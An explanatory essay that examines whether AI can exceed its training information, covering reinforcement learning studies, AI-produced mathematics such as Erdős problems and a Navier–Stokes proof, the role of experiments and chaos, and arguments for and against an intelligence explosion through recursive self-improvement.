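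The same difference appeared in a small simulation with answers of 128 tokens. For 4 of the 32 types of input, the base model's chance of being right was below one in a trillion. Training on final verdicts never improved that chance for any of the four, while training on process rewards raised their average. But the process verifier has to recognize the right path at every step, so it supplies far more information than a final verdict, and nobody has such a verifier for most hard problems.

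The theorem covers the worst case and assumes that each problem has exactly one correct response. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, each of which can be worded in many ways, so a model is more likely to find one by chance. The simplified model also learns only its final layer, while training a real model can change how it represents problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared a real base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with its post-trained version on 500 mathematics problems and found that both failed completely on the hardest ones. But they drew 64 samples per problem, and a solution with a 1-in-1,000 chance per sample would appear in only about 6 percent of such tests. Failing all 64 attempts therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't produce a solution.

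### Longer training and help from a teacher

Most people who dispute the limit say that the experiments stopped too early or used the wrong problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is one of the studies suggesting that it could. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as evidence that longer and carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve.

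*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) gives evidence both for and against the view that reinforcement learning adds abilities a model did not get from text. After a short run had apparently stopped improving, the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent on a lenient measure meant to separate reasoning from formatting, so the extra training seems to have improved reasoning, although formatting accounted for a much larger share of the total gain. The researchers also examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29, which isn't very surprising because it solved them on about 24 percent of single attempts. Harder problems would better test whether training can create solutions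 the model could not find before.

Cai and colleagues targeted the harder problems. A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so ordinary training doesn't help with problems just beyond its ability. Their method first makes 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of the model's ability. A teacher then supplies worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit. After a little fine-tuning on those solutions, the model goes through reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and the cycle repeats.

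Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each went through three rounds of training and were tested on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. Their average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts. After training, the models could solve 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, so the total fell by 188.

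These gains are less impressive on a closer look. Each AIME has just 30 problems, so a single problem moves a score by 3.3 points, and the two AIMEs make up two-thirds of the average. For one of the five models, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the problem-by-problem count gives 86. The comparison models also did surprisingly poorly. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.0 percent on MATH500 in a single attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning and 63.9 percent with the new method. Yue and colleagues got the same base model to 74.4 percent in 150 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. The two studies used different training problems and test conditions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap.

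The teacher's solutions are outside information, as in distillation, so the result doesn't refute the claim that verdicts alone leave a model within its base model's reach. It does suggest that a few dozen examples can be enough to make a new class of problems learnable, after which the model can learn mostly from verdicts, which are easy to produce. If that holds up, the limit is much less rigid than the original pass@k curves implied.

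### From small models to frontier ones

None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, while leading models can have over a trillion. A larger base model should solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce. It is harder to say whether a larger model would also be better at finding solutions that its base model almost never produces.

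The training runs were also small. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million, according to Thinking Machines Lab, and companies now have reason to use many more. The experiments also mostly used self-contained problems that were graded once, at the end. In an environment where a model can run commands and respond to the results, it may encounter things that its base model would never have written unprompted. Yue and colleagues suggest such interaction as a possible way past the limit.

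Another weakness is the heavy reliance on Qwen models. Their pre-training included data chosen to improve mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning has contributed. A base model that has seen a lot of worked mathematics will already be able to produce most of the solutions at least occasionally. Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for some of its experiments for this reason. Yue and colleagues' Llama results point in the same direction as their Qwen results, which reduces this concern, but they come from a single Llama model.

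Making abilities reliable could also create new ones over a long enough run. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so a pass@1,024 test would almost certainly record it as unsolvable. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model will complete the long task 82 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to do the whole task is, in practice, new. Training could then continue on tasks that were previously too hard to produce any successes.

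New mathematics from frontier systems can't settle the dispute either, because it doesn't show how often the base model would have found the same proof. Settling the dispute would take pass@k curves for a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts.

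## Which problems need new observations

How far a model could pass human experts on a problem depends on what stands between the existing data and the answer. There are four main possibilities:

- Computation alone: the answer follows from what people already know, as in mathematics and much of programming, and someone only has to work it out.
- Connections among published findings: the pieces are in print, but nobody has put them together.
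- New experiments: existing records fit several answers, and only a further measurement can decide between them.
- Chance or chaos: even excellent measurements leave the outcome open.

A single project can involve all four. Someone developing a drug might calculate how a molecule binds to a protein, find a relevant result in a journal from another field, test the drug for side effects, and still be unable to predict which patients will respond.

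### Problems that need only computation

In mathematics, and in programming with a complete specification, the information limit doesn't restrict a model's skill. (The standard axioms may leave a few conjectures undecidable, and no amount of computation will settle those.) Only the compute limit remains, so the practical question is how much today's models can work out.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested this on unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming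 language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra brought its total to 5 in further attempts, some with bigger budgets. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has this property, and its largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of $n$ such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that larger sets can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the conjecture is false.

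Erdős had also expected the opposite answer to another of the five. A model that followed expert opinion would have tried to prove two false statements. Nobody had published any of the five answers, so existing data implied them only in the sense that the axioms did. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a new solution can still be a rearrangement of familiar ideas, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether it is. After a first look, they think Astra's six successful attempts at one problem used three distinct arguments.

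The Lean checker makes errors in the proofs very unlikely. The main remaining risk is that someone translated a problem into Lean incorrectly. The requirement to use Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that code rebuilt an established result that Lean's library didn't yet include.

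By October 29, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published that month, written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Human review is slower. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, none had been peer-reviewed, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, although Bloom thought they were big news.

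The count of 722 manuscripts doesn't show how often the model failed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The 68 problems are better evidence because Bloom chose them beforehand. A quarter of them were solved within three months, though that count includes solutions by humans as well as AI. Solving problems is also only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

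### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

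The proof needed no new measurements, but it drew on recent human work. Over the previous few years, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct an external force that makes a fluid blow up. In early September, two other mathematicians used that method, with help from AI, on a fluid without friction. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished its proof less than a day later. The company had started its attempt after hearing rumors that the two had solved a related problem, which hinted that such problems were within reach. The proof therefore partly extended published methods, although the remaining step may have been very hard.

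The official wording of the prize problem allows an external force, but most researchers wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem is not. A verifier checks a proof only against the problem as written, so it can't show whether that problem captures what people wanted to know.

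Mathematicians believe that the proof is technically correct, but they have so far learned little from its 166 dense pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and argues that at least one estimate is weaker in the Lean version. If so, the Lean check doesn't certify the written argument at that point. This wouldn't by itself undermine the theorem, since the Lean code could still prove it by a slightly different route. But people would have to check for themselves that the final Lean statement matches the prize problem and, if they want to rely on the written proof, that it is sound.

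### Connections among published findings

Some answers are already published, or follow from papers that nobody has connected. A model has an advantage in finding these answers because no person can read more than a small part of the scientific literature.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. His website listed the problems as "open" only because he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim. The results were not evidence of new mathematics, but they showed that a model could find papers that a leading specialist had missed.

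Bringing a technique from one field to another is more ambitious. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques led to solutions to other important problems.

Writing in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee expects models that learn from existing knowledge to plateau, even if future models learn far more from each document than current ones do. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the field after 20 textbooks. Reading 200 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because the other 180 mostly cover what she already knows.

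The example is convincing partly because all the books are about physics. If the other 180 covered fields such as chemistry, statistics and engineering, the student might notice connections that no physicist had seen. She could also keep getting better at physics without reading another book, since a person can know Maxwell's equations without having worked out everything that follows from them. Lee's argument works better for facts than for skill, because a model that has read everything will run out of new facts but may still have a lot to work out.

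Lee also points out that much valuable knowledge is held in private databases and by people who design rockets or run factories, so a model trained on public text lacks it. This barrier is easier to remove than a lack of experiments, because an organization can give a model its records, but Lee expects many organizations to keep their best knowledge to themselves.

Within the published literature, a model could probably go well beyond any single expert. In the empirical sciences, though, a new connection between published findings is usually only a hypothesis. If one paper reports that a drug lowers a hormone and another links the hormone to a disease, a model can suggest that the drug might treat the disease, but someone still has to run a trial to find out whether it does.

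### Problems that need new experiments

Lee's main example of a problem that needs new observations is finding a good light bulb filament, for which Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials. A chess program can look ahead because it knows the rules exactly, but Lee argues that inventors, generals and company founders have to try things and see what happens. That is slow and usually requires help from other people.

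A commenter on Lee's essay objects that chess is also far too complicated to search completely, and that AI has beaten almost all human players at StarCraft, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. But StarCraft runs on a computer, so a program can practice against the real rules as often as its developers like, which isn't possible with a war or a new drug.

Lee put his objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that takes over the world with nanotechnology. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer might need fewer tests. Some structures might work only if a physical quantity has exactly the right value, so someone would have to measure it. But a superintelligence could choose, from a huge range of possible designs, one that works despite the uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone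 measuring them.

An invention may not need thousands of trials if its design is robust enough to work despite some uncertainty. Engineers already leave safety margins so that they don't have to know everything exactly. But to choose a robust design, they have to know roughly how large the uncertainties are, and that knowledge comes from earlier experiments. Some designs also depend on precision, such as Lego bricks, which fit together reliably because their manufacturer controls their dimensions very carefully. A model might be able to skip most of the testing in a well-studied field, but in a new one it might lack information about what its design has to withstand.

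Even a large reduction in testing would leave some experiments to do. If a model could use existing evidence to rule out 95 percent of Edison's 1,600 materials, it would still have to test the other 80 in a laboratory. It would be about 20 times as efficient as Edison, which could put it far ahead of any human inventor.

A recent dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from the experiments it depends on. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be true. If the Copenhagen group is right, at least some of the relevant observations came from human researchers, and it is unclear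 how much Claude added by interpreting them. Confirming a claim about an enzyme also requires testing what the enzyme does, whereas a program can confirm a proof by checking each step.

### How much a little data can reveal

People may greatly underestimate what existing observations imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the roughly 4.2 million bits received turn out to encode a picture. From a series of such pictures, ten years apart, people work out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from.

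Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even so, 40 perfectly informative bits could pick out one possibility among about a trillion. He thinks even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He also claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

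In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions and that objects accelerate. But successive frames are nearly the same, so each adds less, and a video can have millions of bits without containing the information needed to deduce general relativity.

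Gravity is a good example. Newton's law gives the force between two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart, as

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} \approx \frac{6.7 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about a billionth of a meter toward the other in ten seconds. (The essay's figure is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) No webcam could detect that movement, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. In the video, the two apples would fall side by side. To an observer who had never heard of the Earth, that would look like evidence against the idea that masses attract each other. The video would also fit a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a world where the ground pulls on everything with a constant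 force.

Evidence that favors general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to find. Astronomers got some from Mercury, whose orbit differs from Newton's prediction by only about a hundredth of a degree per century. The apple and grass in titotal's example images were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory.

Part of the disagreement is over what Yudkowsky meant. He says that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, which titotal takes to mean giving it a fairly high probability. A commenter on titotal's essay argues that the two theories may be about equally simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics, which might therefore take both seriously from the start. This plausibly explains how a mind could think of the right theory, but to know that it is right, the mind needs observations that the alternatives don't fit. This is true even in Yudkowsky's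 story, where the second picture rules out one of the two leading theories and the third forces a major change to the other.

A language model has far more data than three frames of video, since its training text can include centuries of measurements from experiments designed to isolate one variable at a time. It might find a law in those records that every physicist has missed, as Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in Brahe's observations. But it can do this only if someone has already recorded the right quantity precisely enough.

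### Chance and chaos

More intelligence helps least when the outcome depends on chance, or on details too small to measure. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use chaos theory to show that some abilities have a ceiling that even unlimited intelligence couldn't raise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $\varepsilon_0$ doubles at every step, the error after $n$ steps is

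$$\varepsilon_n = 2^n \varepsilon_0$$

If an error doubles at each step, ten steps multiply it by 1,024, so an error of a thousandth of a degree in the starting temperature grows to about one degree. Forecasting 20 steps ahead with the same accuracy would require knowing the starting temperature to within about a millionth of a degree. Every further ten steps would require measuring it about a thousand times more precisely. Quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurement, so at some point no further improvement is possible.

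Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson report that detailed forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from historical averages. A superintelligence with better instruments and models could extend that period somewhat, but it couldn't predict whether a particular town will get rain on a particular afternoon next year.

An AI might be able to predict how often it will rain in a place even when it can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day. In many chaotic systems, the long-run statistics are predictable even though individual events are not, and an AI could be better than people at finding such patterns. In other systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior impossible to predict, but they acknowledge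 that the science isn't settled.

Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a ceiling on prediction doesn't mean human experts are close to it. He cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and accountants showed real expertise, while parole officers and stock brokers did badly. One reason is that some professions get quick, clear feedback on their judgments and others don't. If parole officers do badly because they get poor feedback, a model could surpass them by learning from records of what happened to thousands of people after release. But if stock brokers do badly mainly because short-term prices are close to random, learning from past records would give a model little advantage over them.

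## Whether passing nearly all humans leads to unlimited self-improvement

Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Written out in full, his argument needs at least four premises:

1. An AI system becomes better than people at designing AI.
2. It uses this ability to build a better successor.
3. Each improvement makes the next one larger, or quicker to achieve.
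4. Nothing else that the process depends on runs short.

Passing nearly all humans doesn't by itself satisfy the first premise, because professional AI researchers could still be better at AI research. Training information matters when the model builds its successor, which can improve only by learning something new or by making better use of what earlier models learned. Information could also run short, as could computing power, human labor and time.

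Definitions of an "explosion" in AI capabilities differ in how much self-improvement they require. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) requires much less, only that AI compress advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Physical limits almost certainly rule out infinite capability, and therefore unlimited self-improvement. Someone who accepts this could still expect ten years of progress in one year, and most of the current dispute is about that possibility.

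### When gains shrink, repeat or grow

Suppose that the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's ability on some scale. What happens next depends on how each gain compares with the one before:

| Size of each gain | First three gains | Total after 10 rounds | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the last | 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 20 | Never passes 20 |
| 90 percent of the last | 10, 9, 8.1 | 65 | Never passes 100 |
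| Equal to the last | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | Grows without bound at a steady rate |
| 20 percent larger than the last | 10, 12, 14.4 | 260 | Accelerates |

If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is a fraction $q$ of the one before, the total gain approaches $10/(1-q)$ points. This limit rises steeply as $q$ gets close to 1, reaching 1,000 points at $q = 0.99$. A system could therefore far surpass human ability before its improvement levels off.

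The table assumes every round takes the same amount of time. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many equal gains would fit into two years. Real rounds can't keep shrinking like that forever, because training and testing a model takes time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

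Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in terms economists use for research. They define algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method needs half as much computation, $A$ doubles. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. Whether progress sustains its own acceleration depends on

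$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which efficiency improves and $C$ is the capability of AI systems. The term $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. The product describes the feedback from AI: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

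If $\mathcal{E}$ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises. At 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it rises. For example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate if $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.5 and doubles it if $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.5. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ has been well below 1, so an explosion would need strong feedback from AI.

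Even strong feedback can be temporary. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then eliminating that half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". Some processes also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

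Data could limit the feedback in a similar way, because models need data as well as good algorithms. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have. If so, a data shortage needn't stop that progress. Beren Millidge argues instead that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as better filtering of web pages. If Millidge is right, an AI building better successors has to keep finding or making better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect filtering is a one-time boost, but they think AI could help design new reinforcement learning environments.

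### A model that trains only on its own output

The claim that an AI is bounded by its training information is strongest when nothing from outside reaches the training process. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study "self-evolution", in which a language model writes its own questions, answers them and trains on the results over many rounds. They prove that a fully closed loop can't gain information.

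Let $X$ be whatever the model is trying to learn, $P_t$ its parameters at round $t$, and $Q_t$ the data it generates in that round. The next parameters, $P_{t+1}$, depend only on $P_t$ and $Q_t$, which gives the chain

$$X \to P_t \to (P_t, Q_t) \to P_{t+1}$$

By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X)$$

so the model never has more information about $X$ after a round than before it. The proof assumes that the steps that generate data and train the model use no signal about $X$ beyond what the parameters already contain, and that any randomness is unrelated to $X$. A model that doesn't know the melting point of a new alloy could write a million pages about the alloy and train on all of them, and it still wouldn't know. A single laboratory measurement would break the assumption.

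Wang and colleagues' result, like the data-processing inequality itself, doesn't limit skill at tasks such as multiplication, where the rules already determine every answer. It sounds like a limit on skill because they describe $X$ as a "target capability".

Their experiments show that a model can improve without outside answers. Their method trains the model toward whichever answer it gives most often, and stops when further rounds contain little that is new. It raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 53.6 percent. The model presumably made better use of what it had learned in pre-training, much as a majority vote among authors can be more accurate than any one of them.

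Such gains didn't last when training continued. Wang and colleagues ran six existing methods for 15 rounds each, and in every case accuracy rose, leveled off and then fell. With the simplest method, accuracy peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent. The model also became more repetitive, with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem falling from 2.6 to 1.4.

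That run is weak evidence for the theorem, however, because checking the model's answers against the true ones gave it outside information in every round. The model got worse anyway, so a verifier doesn't guarantee improvement. If training keeps reinforcing the few methods a model already prefers, the model can lose other correct methods it used only occasionally.

Zenil and colleagues argue that a model that merely learns to match its own output has no reason to get better. Let $Q$ be the probabilities that the old model gives to each possible text, and $R$ the probabilities given by its successor. If the successor trains on the old model's output, its expected loss is

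$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ does not depend on the successor. The other term measures the mismatch between the two models and reaches its minimum of zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor under this objective is an exact copy.

Training is never perfect, so a real successor will differ from the old model. Those differences are as likely to be harmful or neutral as useful unless something selects among them. Majority voting is one way to select, as long as the most common answer is usually right.

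### Model collapse

The best-known danger of training on generated text is model collapse, in which successive models lose rare material and amplify errors. After a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues publicized the problem, some people concluded that AI-written text on the internet would ruin future models.

Zenil and colleagues give a simple example of the mechanism. Each generation consists of $N$ samples from a distribution, and the frequencies in those samples become the next distribution. By chance, some rare outcomes won't appear in a sample, and they can't appear in any later one. The chance that two random draws differ, a standard measure of diversity, falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ each generation. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations.

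Collapse is much less of a threat if developers keep the original data. Later research found that adding generated text to real text, instead of replacing it, can prevent the decline. Even a shrinking share of real data can be enough. In another of Zenil and colleagues' models, each new distribution mixes some outside data with the previous distribution. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 rounds, although outside data makes up just 1 percent of the last mixture. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. (Both figures assume samples large enough that chance fluctuations don't matter.)

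### How outside information enters

A self-improvement loop can run without people and still be open to outside information. Zenil and colleagues imagine an autonomous scientific agent that reads instruments, runs experiments and sends its conjectures to independent checkers. Such an agent might need hardly any human help, but it would still get its evidence from the world.

Users can provide outside signals, as can the verifiers and experiments described earlier. A programmer who reports that a suggested fix crashed a particular machine gives the model a fact it may have had no way to work out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic form of feedback, in which more capable AI raises output and the higher output pays for more data and computing power. This could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing directly to AI research.

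Extra computation adds no facts about the world, but it can draw out more of what a model's existing information implies.

Since models can now produce ideas very easily, Zenil and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be deciding which ideas are right. In chess, the rules determine who won, but they define only one bounded task. An intelligence explosion is supposed to extend across many fields, including some where nobody yet knows what to measure. A system working in such a field would have to improve its own tests. If it also relied on its own opinion to judge those tests, its scores could keep rising without its ability improving.

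This is a serious problem for self-improvement in general, but less so for AI research, where developers can test a new training method by checking whether the resulting model solves more problems.

### The cost of text from smarter authors

In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion), Roger Dearnaley objects that self-improvement would be expensive. He starts from his most generous guess, a language model that can simulate authors with an IQ of 240. To go further, the model needs a large amount of text at that level, and the simulated authors have to write it.

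Dearnaley treats an IQ of 240 as 2.4 times the ability of an average person and assumes that simulating it takes 2.4 times the computation. By the scaling laws behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a model with 2.4 times as many parameters should train on 2.4 times as much text. Every word of that text also costs 2.4 times as much to generate, so the total is

$$2.4 \times 2.4 = 5.76$$

or about 5.8 times the cost of generating an internet's worth of text at the level of an average person. In general, authors $k$ times as capable cost $k^2$ times as much. At ten times the average, the cost would be 100 times as high.

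If available computing power grows only $k$-fold between generations, each generation takes $k$ times as long as the one before, so progress would continue but slow down. With $k = 2.4$, if the first generation took one year, the second would take 2.4 years and the third nearly 6.

Some of Dearnaley's assumptions favor an intelligence explosion. He suspects that the computation needed rises faster than IQ, and he leaves out the cost of physical experiments, although he finds it highly implausible that none would be necessary. Simulated scientists who ran no experiments could write brilliant papers about existing results, but the papers would contain no new observations.

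Dearnaley makes other assumptions that favor his conclusion. He expects language models to keep needing enormous amounts of text, and he rejects Sam Altman's suggestion that smarter systems could learn from much less. People learn from far fewer words, but Dearnaley thinks this is partly because evolution gave the brain many specialized parts. He also thinks other kinds of AI would face a similar difficulty, since a smarter mind needs a culture of equally smart minds to learn from.

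Dearnaley's argument for a slowdown depends mostly on his assumption about computing power. He acknowledges that the extra cost wouldn't stop progress from accelerating as long as each generation of AI can still make hardware much better. His slowdown begins only when hardware gets close to physical limits, and he admits he chose a growth rate for that stage partly because it gives an interesting result.

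Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year since 2010. At that rate, a 5.8-fold increase takes a little over a year. If this growth continued, new generations would arrive about that often, so Dearnaley's computation requirement would limit progress to a steady pace but not stop it.

He later added an exception for fields where checks are quick, reliable and affordable, such as mathematics, actions in simulated environments and perhaps coding. In those fields, a model could generate its own training material and might become far better than humans. He suspects that too few of the skills needed for an intelligence explosion can be checked this way, but he thinks AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might exist long before equally able AI scientists.

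### AI research that produces its own data

The best answer to Dearnaley is that a successor doesn't have to learn from text written by its predecessor. An AI system could invent a better training algorithm, test it on a computer and keep it if it works. The test result is new information, and nobody has to write an internet's worth of text to get it.

Chan and colleagues make this case in detail. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But they point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and attempts that a program can check. AI research is well suited to this approach because AI agents can change code, see what happens and learn which changes speed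 up their own development.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Companies could put software improvements to use almost immediately, whereas they usually have to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

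Much depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which compares the benefits of a growing AI workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI has taken over all AI research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from historical data for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

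The condition that nothing else gets in the way is hard to meet, because millions of automated researchers would all need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The limited available data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, though it might if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

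AI research needs new observations, but many of them can come from running programs. For this kind of research, the claim that self-improvement has a limit therefore depends mostly on computation, and the shortage of human text is not a convincing reason to rule out an intelligence explosion.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Taking both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, they set the return to research at 1. They also estimated that increasing training computation by a factor of about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and assumed that algorithmic progress has the same effect. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each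 extra point raises research productivity by at least

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percent.

To see what AI has achieved so far, they compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

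$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 percent per point. That is well short of 15 percent, which would have required a more than ninefold increase over the same period.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's own impressions. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give about 4 percent per point.

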